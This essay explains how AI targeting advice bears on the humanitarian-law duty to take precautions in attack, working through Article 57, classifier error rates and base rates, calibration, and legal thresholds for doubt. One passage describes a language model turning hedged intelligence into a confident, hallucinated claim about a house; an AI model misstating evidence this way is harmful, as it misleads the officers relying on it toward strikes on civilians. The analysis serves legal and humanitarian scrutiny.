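# Reliance on AI targeting advice and the duty to take precautions in attack

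## What must an attacker check before striking, and where does AI advice come in?

An AI decision support system is software that analyses data and advises human decision-makers but does not itself release weapons. Armed forces use such systems for supply, maintenance, forecasting and targeting, which means choosing what to attack and by what means. In targeting, the advice may be a nomination, which proposes a person or object as a target. It often comes with a probability score, the system's estimate of how likely the person or object is to belong to a class of targets. In a hypothetical example from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), given in its observations on Holland Michel's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024), a system predicts with 85 per cent confidence that a vehicle is an enemy battle tank and recommends striking it with long-range artillery. A person then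 approves or refuses the strike.

The ICRC's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026) describes AI systems that advise on targeting as fully integrated into contemporary armed conflicts. The best known are Lavender, which the Israeli army reportedly used to rate people in Gaza as suspected militants, and the American system Maven.

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, binds the person who approves a strike. Distinction comes first among its rules on attack. A force must tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and direct its operations only against combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Proportionality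 bans an attack on a lawful target if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated. Precautions in attack are the steps a force must take to comply with both rules and keep civilian harm as low as it can. A strike on a munitions factory may satisfy distinction and proportionality but still breach the duty of precaution if the attacker could just as easily have struck after the workers had gone home.

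### Article 57, clause by clause

The main text on precautions is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions (AP I). Quéguiner's *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* (2006) analyzes the article closely from the standpoint of an ICRC legal adviser and treats its clauses as binding standards of conduct rather than recommendations.

Article 57 opens with a duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians and civilian objects in military operations. Quéguiner argues that this is not a preamble, as many lawyers have assumed, because the later clauses apply to "attacks", meaning acts of violence against the enemy, while the first applies to "military operations", which the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol takes to include any activity armed forces carry out with a view to combat. If that is right, constant care already applies when analysts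 assemble a target list, well before anyone plans a particular strike. The American reading is more cautious. The Pentagon's manual ties the phrase to the rest of Article 57, according to Richard's (2019) *Unofficial United States Guide to the First Additional Protocol*, which collects official American statements on the treaty.

The next requirement, verification, is the one on which AI advice bears most directly. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective, that it has no special protection (as a hospital has), and that the Protocol does not otherwise forbid attacking it. According to Quéguiner, a state need not own sophisticated reconnaissance equipment, but it must systematically use the most effective means reasonably available to it. It must gather more information before striking if doubt remains, and update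 its information if time passes between the plan and the attack. He adds that bombing on mere suspicion is a violation in itself. He applies this to American strikes on Iraqi leaders in 2003, which relied partly on intercepts of satellite telephones. Locating a telephone does not establish who is holding it, and in his view an attack on a particular individual requires definite knowledge of that person's name and function. That standard is demanding; the 2016 edition of the American manual, as Richard quotes it, refers to "due regard or diligence" and rejects any absolute requirement to do everything possible.

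The same planners must choose means and methods of attack that avoid civilian harm, or at least minimise it. Methods include the timing and direction of an attack. In the Second World War the Allies bombed some factories in occupied countries on days when the factories were empty. In the 1991 Gulf War commanders advised pilots to attack urban bridges lengthwise, so that bombs falling short or long would land in the river instead of on houses. On means, Quéguiner concludes that states do not have to buy the most precise weapons available, but states that have them must use them where practically possible. A further sub-clause repeats the proportionality rule as an instruction to planners, who must not launch an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive.

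Under Article 57(2)(b), an attacking force must cancel or suspend an approved attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, has special protection, or cannot be struck without excessive harm. On 14 April 1999, after NATO aircraft had attacked a convoy in Yugoslavia several times, planners began to doubt that it was military. They sent a slower aircraft to look, held fire for more than twenty minutes, and called off the operation when they learned that the convoy included civilian vehicles. In the same campaign, a pilot noticed a church beside the radar he was attacking and steered his weapon, already released, into nearby woods.

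Who carries this duty is disputed. Quéguiner holds that it falls on each member of the armed forces who learns something the planners did not know, including a tank driver who sees refugees sheltering under a bridge he has been ordered to destroy. When the US Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewed the Protocol, before the United States decided against ratifying it, they accepted the rest of Article 57 as militarily workable but objected to this clause. They wanted an understanding that it applied only to commanders with authority to terminate an attack, because otherwise a soldier on trial for refusing to fight could plead that he had feared excessive harm. The disagreement also affects AI-assisted attacks, because the person best placed to see that a target was wrongly nominated may be a drone operator who had no part in drawing up the list.

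The duty to warn is the oldest of the precautions and was already in the Lieber Code, the Union army's rules in the American Civil War. An attacker must give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect the civilian population, unless circumstances do not permit it, for example because success depends on surprise. A warning can lose its effect if the attack comes much later. NATO warned the Yugoslav authorities on 12 April 1999 that it might strike the state broadcaster in Belgrade, but struck eleven days later, when people no longer took the threat seriously. Civilians who stay behind after a warning keep their full protection.

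Finally, when several military objectives offer a similar advantage, Article 57(3) requires the attacker to choose the one that endangers civilians least, such as a railway line in open country rather than a station in a town.

### "Feasible" and the reasonable commander

Nearly all of this depends on the word "feasible". When states signed the Protocol, the British delegation defined the word broadly, to include every circumstance relevant to the success of military operations. This seemed to let military interests override humanitarian ones. Britain amended its declaration when it ratified the Protocol, and "feasible" now generally means practicable in the circumstances, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. The American manual uses almost the same wording.

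The standard therefore depends on the circumstances. A force with drones overhead and an hour to spare must do more than an infantry company under fire, because it can. The standard also changes with technology. According to a commentary in the *2023 DoD Manual Revision* series from the Lieber Institute, the law-of-war centre at the US military academy at West Point, the term has evolved alongside new ways of gathering and combining data. If software lets an analyst compare three sources in a minute, the law may now require a check that was once impracticable.

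The feasibility standard also allows for honest mistakes. On Quéguiner's account, a state is not responsible under these rules if its commander took every practicable step and still hit a civilian house, but it is responsible if the commander was negligent.

To tell the two apart, lawyers use the reasonable commander standard, comparing a decision with what a competent commander would have concluded from the information reasonably available at the time. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a version of this test in its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, the Bosnian Serb general who besieged Sarajevo. It considered whether a reasonably well-informed person in his position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

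American official language emphasizes good faith more. When the Department of Defense revised its manual in 2023, its general counsel stressed that the law does not stop commanders from deciding quickly on "good faith assessments of the information available at the time". Another commentary in the Lieber Institute series noted that the revised text still does not put the word "reasonably" before "available". The two formulas differ little in most cases. They could differ more with AI advice, because an officer's trust in a poor system may be sincere without being reasonable.

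### Who is bound

More than 170 states have joined AP I. The United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran and Turkey have not, and their armed forces include several of those most involved in recent wars. These states are still bound by the rules on precautions, because those rules are also customary law (practice that states follow as legally binding, whether or not they have signed a treaty). *Precautions in Attack* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012), part of the ICRC's study of customary law, finds that the duties to take constant care and feasible precautions are customary norms, which apply in civil wars as well as in wars between states.

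The United States accepts most of this. It signed the Protocol in 1977 and declined to ratify it ten years later, when President Reagan called it "fundamentally and irreconcilably flawed", but a State Department lawyer said at the time that the United States supported the principle of taking all practicable precautions. Its reservations concern particular wording. Richard records the American view that the text of Article 57(3), on choosing between targets, is not customary law, although the manual states a similar rule that gives the commander more latitude. In a 2006 ruling on targeted killings, Israel's Supreme Court applied distinction and proportionality as customary law and required well-verified information about a person's identity and activities before an attack. Treaty membership therefore makes less difference to the core duties than to more peripheral rules, such as the one on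 choosing between targets.

### The joint targeting cycle

Large armed forces carry out these duties through a staff procedure. American and NATO doctrine both describe it as a joint targeting cycle of six phases, with slightly different labels. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, surveys the reported and proposed uses of AI, grouping them by a simplified four-phase model. The table sorts the study's examples into the six phases.

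| Phase | What the staff does | Where AI advice enters |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives and guidance | The commander sets the aims of the operation and limits on the use of force | Little so far; wargaming software may shape aims indirectly |
| 2. Target development | Analysts identify possible targets, vet the intelligence, validate each target against the law and the commander's guidance, and list it | Nominations, rankings, matches between one person's pattern of life and that of known suspects |
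| 3. Capabilities analysis | Specialists match weapons to targets and estimate civilian harm | Advice on munitions, estimates of collateral damage, maps of critical infrastructure |
| 4. Decision and force assignment | The commander approves targets and assigns units | Comparison of courses of action and available weapons |
| 5. Mission planning and execution | Units plan in detail, confirm the target and strike | Locating and tracking; alerts that a target has reached a given place |
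| 6. Assessment | Analysts judge the effect and whether to strike again | Damage assessment, after-action reports |

The duty to verify rests on those who "plan or decide", so it applies across phases 2 to 5, while the duty to cancel applies mainly in phase 5. A target nominated in phase 2 therefore still faces several human checks, at least in principle. But a system that ranks targets influences which ones the staff look at. The ICRC's observations on *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* also describe how one system may combine several analyses, each of which used to involve a person, into a single output, leaving people only to approve or reject a finished plan.

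Doctrine distinguishes deliberate targeting, which staffs plan in advance, from dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that appear unexpectedly. In dynamic targeting, units run a compressed sequence within phase 5 of the targeting cycle: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Article 57 still applies, and Quéguiner insists that expedited procedures must leave room for practical precautions. He cites Human Rights Watch's finding from Iraq in 2003 that American collateral damage estimates usually worked rather well for pre-planned targets but much less well for emerging ones.

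### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Public debate about AI in war has mostly concerned autonomous weapons rather than decision support systems. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* (2026) defines autonomous weapons as those that select and apply force to targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them. Some contain no AI, such as the missile defences on many warships, which run on simple rules. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a combatant, it attacks unless something prevents it, whereas the same error by a decision support system causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it.

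The boundary is less firm in practice. Blanchard and Bruun cite the American Patriot air-defence system, which has a manual mode, where an operator decides whether to engage, and an "auto-fire" mode, where the system engages by itself. The classification thus depends on settings, orders and whether the software is directly linked to a weapon. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, finds no agreement even on what "autonomous weapons" means.

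Still, the distinction has had large consequences for regulation. Since 2016, a group of governmental experts in Geneva has worked on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty. Its mandate covers systems that engage targets without human intervention, which leaves out software that only advises. The debate grew out of worries about drones and robotics, and delegates avoided tying it to any particular technology inside the weapon. Decision support was also hard to include because the term covers everything from managing spare parts to planning strikes. It also seemed harmless, because the main objection to autonomous weapons seems not to apply when a human decides.

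National legal reviews of weapons have a similar gap. Article 36 of AP I requires states to examine the legality of new weapons, means and methods of warfare. The ICRC argues that this duty covers decision support software that is part of a weapon platform or influences how forces use weapons, but Blanchard and Bruun report that states have not yet addressed this systematically.

In mid-2025 they found no multilateral forum dedicated to regulating AI decision support. Diplomats have begun to discuss it as part of wider talks on military AI. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), for example, was a briefing for informal exchanges convened by the UN General Assembly in Geneva in June 2026. Talks on regulating autonomous weapons are much further along. The ICRC called the November 2026 review conference of the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional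 Weapons a critical opportunity for states to launch negotiations on binding rules for those weapons.

### What a human reviewer can get wrong

The law places weight on the human decision, so the quality of that decision matters, and people can err by relying on machine advice too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. Psychologists divide its effects into errors of commission, where someone follows a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, where someone misses a problem because the system did not flag it. A reviewer makes an error of commission by accepting a target the system wrongly nominated, and an error of omission by overlooking a family in a building because the software listed it as empty. The ICRC considers automation bias a particular danger under pressure and short deadlines.

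Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject automated advice even when it is right. The psychologists Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named it in 2015. In their experiments, people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes abandoned it for a human forecaster who did worse. In targeting, it could lead an officer to dismiss a correct warning that civilians are present.

Passive approval means confirming a nominated target without an independent check that could have led to its rejection. It is a type of conduct, so it can occur without automation bias, which is a state of mind. An officer who distrusts the system but has no second source and no time to find one still approves passively. Blanchard and Bruun warn that, at worst, a decision support system then effectively works as an autonomous weapon.

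### The dispute

Whether AI advice weakens the duties in Article 57 is disputed. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) argues that these systems are already so involved in identifying, selecting and nominating targets that they may constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. On this view, the duties remain in force but lose their substance. Others reply that the law has not changed. Commanders have always depended on intelligence they did not gather, IHL does not prohibit automated aids, and the person who approves the attack remains responsible for it. A third group expects AI advice to improve precautions, for instance by collecting open-source information about where civilians are or by recommending the weapon likely to harm the fewest of them. The ICRC accepts that commanders may use such tools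 and that careful use could protect civilians, but it thinks that relying solely on one system's output to decide whether a target is lawful is unlikely to satisfy the duty to assess all available information.

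## What does a probability score say about a target, and what does it leave out?

The weight an officer can reasonably give a nomination depends partly on how the system produced it. Many nominations come from a classifier, a program that sorts people or objects into classes by comparing them with examples that humans have sorted.

### From data to nomination

Suppose an army wants to find the members of an armed group among a city's residents. Its commanders and lawyers first decide that members of the group are lawful targets. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, calls this step legal qualification and finds few signs that armed forces intend to use AI for it. The army uses AI afterwards, when it has to work out who belongs to the group.

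Analysts compile training data from records of people they believe are members and people they believe are not. They turn each record into a row of features, such as how often the person changes phones, which numbers the person calls and where the phone is at night. A learning algorithm then searches for a formula that gives high values to the presumed members and low values to everyone else. A simple model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. A large neural network has millions of weights and many intermediate steps, so it is hard to trace why one person scored higher than another.

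After training, the system applies the formula to people whose status nobody knows and gives each a probability score. Someone sets a threshold, and the system nominates everyone who scores above it. The steps are the same for a vehicle in a drone image, but the features are patterns of pixels instead of phone records.

### Proxy features

Wolf distinguishes legally determinative features, which make a person or object a lawful target, from proxy features, which tend to accompany determinative ones. If people are targetable because they carry munitions for an armed group, a system that detects them carrying munitions is using the determinative feature. A uniform is a proxy, because soldiers are lawful targets by belonging to the enemy's armed forces, whatever they wear. In a conventional war, though, uniforms are such a reliable sign of membership that the difference hardly matters.

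Few signs reliably distinguish members of armed groups from the civilians they live among. Lavender reportedly used features such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and frequently changing phones or addresses. None of these features makes someone a lawful target, and each fits many civilians, particularly when war drives people from their homes.

Relying on proxies can still be lawful. Afina (2024), in *Combat Code Compliance*, argues that direct evidence of membership is often unobtainable and that intelligence work has always relied on indirect signs. A system that considers many signs may also be harder to deceive than one that looks only for a single sign, such as a red cross on a roof. But human analysts have also made grave mistakes with proxies. In 1991 the United States bombed the Al-Amiriyah air-raid shelter in Baghdad, which the Pentagon had mistaken for a command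 centre partly because it had barbed wire and protection against electromagnetic pulses. Television footage showed signs marking it as a shelter in Arabic and English.

Several weak proxies together can be strong evidence. In Wolf's hypothetical example, a person who shows all ten of the features a system uses has a 90 per cent probability of belonging to the target class. With nine features, the probability drops to 80 or 75 per cent, depending on which one is missing, and with eight it may be 70 per cent. Other features lower the probability, so if a group has almost no women, being female could reduce the probability of membership to 0.1 per cent.

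The arithmetic behind this is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Suppose 2 per cent of adults are fighters, so the odds of a random adult being one are 1 to 49. Suppose also that each of five traits is three times as common among fighters as among everyone else. For a person with one trait, the odds rise to 3 to 49, a probability of about 6 per cent. If the traits are independent, each further one triples the odds, so a person with all five has odds of 243 to 49, a probability of about 83 per cent.

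The probability depends heavily on whether the five traits are independent. A family that flees bombing changes its address, loses phones and joins new message groups, all for the same reason. If the five traits amount to only two independent pieces of evidence, the odds are 9 to 49, or a probability of about 16 per cent. A classifier can learn to allow for overlaps between traits in its training data, but not for those that arise later, when the war changes how civilians live.

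Using many features creates a further problem, because a system that flags anyone with enough matches on a long list can flag innocent people by chance. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) gives an example with 1,000 items, each of which an innocent person has a 0.5 per cent chance of matching. The probability of matching 15 items chosen in advance is about 3 in 10^35, but a system that accepts any 15 of the 1,000 would flag about 226 innocent people in a city of a million.

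Closer surveillance increases the number of false alerts. Pollanen compares two neighbourhoods of 100,000 innocent people each, one of them watched so heavily that every chance match is four times as likely. With 100 items and an alert threshold of three matches, the lightly watched neighbourhood produces about 1,400 false alerts and the other about 32,300. These figures are illustrative, because Pollanen had no operational data to test them on, and a trained classifier would give informative matches more weight than trivial ones. Still, the comparison suggests that a district under many sensors could produce more target nominations simply because the army has more data about it.

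### How a 1 per cent error rate makes a third of nominations wrong

In a hypothetical territory with 1,000,000 adults, 20,000 are fighters and the rest are civilians. A targeting system correctly nominates 18,000 of the fighters, or 90 per cent. It also nominates 9,800 of the 980,000 civilians, a false positive rate of 1 per cent. About 35 per cent of its 27,800 nominations are therefore wrong.

The reason is the base rate, the share of fighters in the population. There are 49 civilians for every fighter, so even a small error rate among civilians produces many errors. If π is the base rate, s the share of fighters that the system finds and q the false positive rate, then:

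share of wrong nominations = q(1 − π) / (sπ + q(1 − π))

If the same population contained only 2,000 fighters, the unchanged system would be wrong in about 85 per cent of its nominations, compared with about 4 per cent if it contained 200,000.

The false positive rate (1 per cent in the worked example) and the share of wrong nominations (35 per cent) are easy to confuse, partly because writers use one name for both. Wolf first uses "rate of false positives" for the false positive rate, defining it as the rate at which non-targets are wrongly classified as targets. In later examples, Wolf uses the same phrase for the share of wrong nominations, describing a system that is wrong about two of every ten people it classifies as targets. Wolf's legal argument depends on the second figure. Wolf argues that a precaution that halves the errors brings more humanitarian benefit, and is therefore more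 likely to be feasible, when two in ten nominations are wrong than when one in a hundred is. A commander who mistook the 1 per cent for the share of wrong nominations would greatly underestimate the value of further checks.

Other headline figures mislead in similar ways. Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, cites a 2018 finding that British police trials of live face recognition had a false recognition rate of 95 per cent. That was the share of matches that were wrong, not the share of passers-by who were misidentified. Accuracy is even more misleading. The system in the worked example classifies 98.8 per cent of adults correctly, but a system that nominated nobody would classify 98 per cent correctly.

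A real case shows the same effect on a larger scale. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces June 2012 slides in which the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, described a search for al-Qaeda couriers. The agency used 80 features of phone behaviour to score about 55 million phone identities seen in Pakistan, and had seven identities of known couriers to train on. When allowed to miss half of the couriers, one version of the classifier raised false alarms on 0.18 per cent of other phones. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* calculated that this rate would mean about 99,000 false positives among 55 million records.

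More training data cut the false alarm rate to 0.008 per cent, which would still mean about 4,400 false alarms. For even half of the alarms to be correct, Pakistan would have needed about 8,800 couriers. A miss rate estimated from seven examples is also very uncertain. Among the phones that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore, the one with the highest score probably belonged to a man who worked for Al Jazeera. Afina treats this as a misidentification resulting from the nature of his activities, and a reporter who covers militants may well travel much as a courier does. The slides describe an experiment and do not show that anyone ordered an attack on the basis of a score.

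### What happens when the threshold moves

An army can reduce wrong nominations by raising the threshold, but it then misses more fighters. In Wolf's example, a person who fully matches a profile has a 99 per cent probability of being a target, but only half of all targets fully match it. Lowering the required match to 90 per cent finds more of the other half but also picks out more civilians.

The table extends the worked example to three thresholds. The middle row repeats the figures above, and the other two rows are equally hypothetical.

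| Threshold | Fighters found | False positive rate | Correct nominations | Wrong nominations | Share of wrong nominations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 0.1% | 12,000 | 980 | 8% |
| Middle | 90% | 1% | 18,000 | 9,800 | 35% |
| Low | 97% | 5% | 19,400 | 49,000 | 72% |

The added names are less accurate than the averages in the last column suggest. Lowering the threshold from high to middle adds 6,000 fighters and 8,820 civilians, so most of the new nominations are wrong. Lowering it from middle to low adds 1,400 fighters and 39,200 civilians, or 28 civilians for each fighter. An army that lowers its threshold because it has run out of targets is adding the people about whom the evidence is weakest. These figures describe the list before anyone reviews it, and the number of mistaken strikes also depends on the reviewer's detection rate.

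### Calibration

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. If scores are calibrated, nine in ten people who score 90 per cent are fighters, and one in ten is not, even when the system works as designed. Wolf uses the figure this way in the ten-feature example.

Calibration alone does not make a system useful. If 2 per cent of a population are fighters, a system that gave everyone a score of 2 per cent would be perfectly calibrated but would not help tell fighters from civilians. A score between 1 and 100 is also not necessarily a probability. Wolf interprets Lavender's reported ratings both as the probability that a person was a militant and as a measure of how closely the person matched the profile. These can differ widely, since someone with 90 per cent of the listed traits may be far less than 90 per cent likely to be a fighter.

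Readers of a score can also easily confuse the probability that a nominated person is a fighter with the share of fighters the system finds. In the worked example, the system finds 90 per cent of fighters, but the probability that a person it nominates is a fighter is only about 65 per cent. Pollanen identifies this kind of mistake as the prosecutor's fallacy, known from trials in which lawyers present the rarity of a chance match as if it were the probability of guilt.

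Calibration also holds only for a particular population. An army might take a system calibrated for a territory where 2 per cent of adults are fighters and use it in a quieter district where the figure is 0.2 per cent. Even if fighters and civilians behave the same way in both places, a person in the quieter district whose displayed score is 90 per cent would have only about a 47 per cent probability of being a fighter.

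To check calibration, an army has to find out who the nominated people really were. That is difficult in war, because the dead cannot be questioned and the enemy may control the area. If the army records everyone it kills on the system's advice as a fighter, its records will confirm the scores regardless of who those people really were.

### Training data and changed conditions

A classifier inherits the errors and gaps in its training data. Wolf imagines data in which most of the targets belong to ethnic group A and most of the civilians to group B. The system may then learn to treat the appearance or dress of group A as a sign of being a target. If the army deploys it where the civilians also belong to group A, it will wrongly nominate more of them. The labels can also be wrong. If analysts mistakenly listed police officers or relief workers as members of an armed group, the system will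 look for similar people, and a test against the same labels will count the results as successes.

Conditions in the field may also differ from test conditions. Andersin notes that face recognition works best when light and angle are controlled, as at a passport desk, while dust, poor light and moving people reduce its accuracy in war. Viveros Álvarez, on the ICRC's law and policy blog, gives another example: if fighters misuse one school bus or ambulance, a system might then treat all such vehicles as military objectives. Afina notes that the NSA's 0.18 per cent came from controlled testing and may not hold on the ground.

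A classifier can assign a score of 95 per cent to an object unlike anything in its training data, because its formula returns a number for any input. Developers can add a separate check for unfamiliar inputs, but an officer who sees only the score cannot tell whether they did.

### Legal facts that a score may miss

Even a correct classification can lead to an unlawful attack. Fighters who surrender or are incapacitated by wounds are *hors de combat* (out of the fight), and the law protects them. But a score computed from their phone records and past contacts does not change. Wolf mentions this exception in a footnote and sets it aside to keep the argument readable. According to Afina, software that accounted for surrender would have to recognise gestures and speech, including local expressions and customs, and change its assessment at once. Some of the 18,000 "correct" nominations in the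 worked example could therefore be people it would be unlawful to attack by the time of a strike.

Civilians may lawfully be targeted only while they take a direct part in hostilities, but a classifier usually uses data on behaviour collected over weeks or months. Andersin describes how a system could label someone a participant because they share enough characteristics with a known one. That resemblance may be a reason to investigate, but participation consists of specific acts at a specific time. Viveros Álvarez objects that forecasts from past behaviour cannot properly establish whether an attack is lawful in the circumstances at the time.

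A building's use can also change. Afina imagines an object that a system rates as 80 per cent likely to be a lawful target, when it is a command centre by day and a civilian shelter by night. Whether it is a lawful target depends on the hour, which the single figure obscures. An entry in a target database can be out of date, and a score computed from it may be accurate about the past but not the present. *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026) reports Bloomberg's finding that outdated data contributed to the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in early 2026, which killed at least 123 children.

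Finally, a score is attached to a database record, and the army still has to find the person. Wolf treats identification and location as a separate stage with its own errors. As with the satellite telephones in Iraq in 2003, someone else may be carrying a tracked phone. If 65 per cent of nominations are right and the tracking leads to the right person 90 per cent of the time, only about 58 per cent of strikes would hit a fighter, assuming nobody catches the errors before the strike.

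### When the advice is text

A decision support system may present its advice in sentences written by a language model, which generates text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word. Suppose the model receives three reports about a house. An informant thinks that fighters may have met there, a drone operator saw two men carrying a long object, and an intercept places a suspect's phone somewhere in the district. The model might report that the house is a meeting place for armed fighters. That summary omits the informant's uncertainty, turns the long object into a weapon, and links the phone to the house rather than the district. A calibrated classifier working from the same evidence might have returned 55 per cent, which an officer would have recognised as little better than even odds.

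The probabilities a language model calculates are about words. A high probability for "fighters" means that the word is a likely continuation of the text, not that fighters are likely to be in the house. If an officer asks the model for a percentage, the number it produces is also generated text. Unless someone has compared many such percentages with known outcomes, there is no reason to assume that they are calibrated. Viveros Álvarez also warns of hallucinations, outputs that describe patterns or objects that do not exist. In fluent prose, these can look just like well-founded statements.

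Text does have an advantage over a bare number, because it can include sources, the reasoning behind an inference and a note of what is missing. A summary that kept the informant's "may" and linked each claim to the original report could help a reviewer more than "55 per cent" would. Afina argues that showing a commander the system's uncertainty could prompt a further check of the target. A confidently worded paragraph hides that uncertainty, so the commander loses that prompt to check.

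## Can a number stand in for legal judgement about doubt and civilian harm?

If a calibrated system rates a man as 65 per cent likely to be a fighter, there is a 35 per cent chance that he is a civilian. Additional Protocol I has a rule for such doubt but sets no percentage. The proportionality rule forbids "excessive" civilian harm but also sets no figure. Decision support systems can put numbers on both the doubt and the harm, and a commander may be tempted to treat those numbers as the legal answer.

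### The rule on doubt

Under Article 50(1), a person "shall be considered to be a civilian" in case of doubt. Article 52(3) applies a similar presumption to objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house, a school or a place of worship. An attacker who is in doubt must presume that the enemy is not using them to contribute effectively to military action.

Taken literally, the two articles would forbid an attack whenever any doubt remained. Schmitt and Schauss, two scholars at the US Naval War College, reject that reading in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (2019) because states have always attacked some targets despite some doubt. For them, the open question is how much doubt makes an attack unlawful.

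The diplomats who negotiated the Protocol between 1974 and 1977 had chances to settle it. Belgium and Britain proposed that the presumption hold until there were "reasonable grounds for supposing" that a person was about to commit a hostile act, but the conference rejected the amendment. Delegates also debated an exception for buildings in contact zones, where opposing troops meet. Its supporters feared that soldiers would ignore a presumption that put them in danger. The final text does not include one.

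Britain and France restored some of that latitude when they ratified, by declaring that the presumption does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops or preserve the military situation. The British manual presumes that a person is a civilian only if "substantial doubt" remains after the commander has assessed the information available from all sources. Schmitt and Schauss observe that, under these caveats, military needs partly determine which doubts are substantial. The same 35 per cent might rule out a planned strike on a house but not return fire from a platoon that believes it is being shot at from there.

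The United States long denied that customary law contained a presumption of civilian status. The Pentagon's 2015 manual warned that a presumption might demand more certainty than war allows, and might encourage defenders to stop separating their forces from civilians. The Pentagon reversed its position on 31 July 2023. Under the revised text, commanders "must presume that persons or objects are protected" unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. The Pentagon's general counsel described this as a legal duty.

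The practical change may be smaller than the reversal suggests. In the revised text, the presumption is a "starting point" for good-faith judgement, and a footnote is included to keep readers from misunderstanding it. One commentary in the Lieber Institute series called the civilian presumption a misnomer. The word "indicates" also doesn't specify a level of certainty, so an officer with a 65 per cent score could argue that the information indicates a military objective, and a critic could reply that it does so only weakly.

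American lawyers disagreed about the revision. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War*, found that the revision significantly changed the department's interpretation of the law but left confusion about how to implement it. *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) called the change a well-meant mistake that could endanger both groups. Contributors to the Lieber Institute series also disagreed about whether American forces had been applying such a presumption before the revision.

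### How sure must an attacker be?

Lawyers agree that, at a minimum, an attack may not rest on speculation about what a person or object is. The American manual ruled that out even while it rejected the presumption. Lawyers disagree about whether the certainty required above that minimum is fixed or depends on the situation.

A score would be easiest to compare with a fixed level of certainty. The rules for American troops in Afghanistan and Iraq required "positive identification" before firing, defined as "reasonable certainty" that the target was legitimate. In 2013 the Obama administration required "near certainty" for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields. Schmitt and Schauss treat such standards as policy, which may be stricter than the law. They dislike the word "positive" because it suggests a fixed threshold that the law does not contain.

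The law professor Geoffrey Corn proposes several levels of certainty, borrowed from American constitutional rules on searches. An attacker would need only reasonable suspicion to strike regular enemy troops and equipment, but probable cause to strike an object that civilians normally use. For a civilian who seems to be taking part in hostilities, the attacker would need a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not), and for unconventional targets far from any active fighting, something like clear and convincing proof. Under this scheme, a 65 per cent score might be enough for a suspected participant in a battle but too low for a suspect in a quiet town.

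Adil Haque, another law professor, sets reasonable belief as the minimum. The evidence that someone is a lawful target must clearly outweigh the evidence that they are not, and it must be weighty or reliable enough to justify forming a belief at all. The required certainty rises as the danger of holding fire falls. Suppose a soldier sees three armed men. If he thinks they are about to attack a much larger number of people, a reasonable belief is enough. If they threaten only about three people, he needs reasonable confidence. If they pose no immediate threat, he must be reasonably convinced that they are insurgents. Haque bases this on the moral claim that killing an innocent person is worse than mistakenly sparing a dangerous one who may go on to kill.

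The ICRC also favours a standard that varies. Its 2009 guidance on civilians who take part in hostilities refers to the certainty that an attacker can reasonably achieve in the circumstances. Relevant factors include the available intelligence, the urgency, and the harm a wrong decision would do to the attacker's own forces or to protected people. On this view the doubt rule, like the duty to verify, requires more of an officer who has time to look again.

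### Doubt as a formula

Schmitt and Schauss make the balance between military need and humanitarian concern explicit. On their account, doubt about a target's identity does not bar an attack if

VDE × PDE > VUH × PUH

Here VDE is the value of the effect the attacker wants and PDE the probability of achieving it. VUH is the weight of the harm to civilians or civilian objects if the attacker has misidentified the target, and PUH the probability of that harm. They break down the two probabilities further:

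PDE = PTI × PKD × NKD

PUH = PTM × PKD

PTI is the probability that the identification is correct, and PTM is the probability that the target is really a protected person or object. PKD is the probability that the strike kills or damages its target. NKD measures how closely that death or damage is connected to the effect the attacker wants. For example, NKD is lower when an insurgent group can replace a killed leader within a day than when his death would paralyse the group.

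For a strike on a person, PKD is usually the same on both sides, because a bomb is as likely to kill a civilian as a fighter in the same room. It therefore cancels out. Since PTM equals 1 − PTI, the condition becomes

PTI > VUH / (VUH + VDE × NKD)

This gives the minimum certainty for each target. Suppose the harm of killing one civilian by mistake has a weight of 1. The attacker must be more than 50 per cent sure if the military value of killing the suspect, after allowing for NKD, is also 1. For a low-level fighter with a value of 0.25, the minimum is 80 per cent. For a senior commander with a value of 9, the minimum is 10 per cent, so the attack could pass the test even if the person targeted were probably a civilian.

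Schmitt and Schauss give no such numbers, and they warn that applying their formulas mechanically would badly distort their intent. They regard the formulas as a way to think about which considerations interact. They think nobody can calculate the value of an attack's effect, but that competent commanders usually have a sense of how important a target is and how likely an operation is to succeed.

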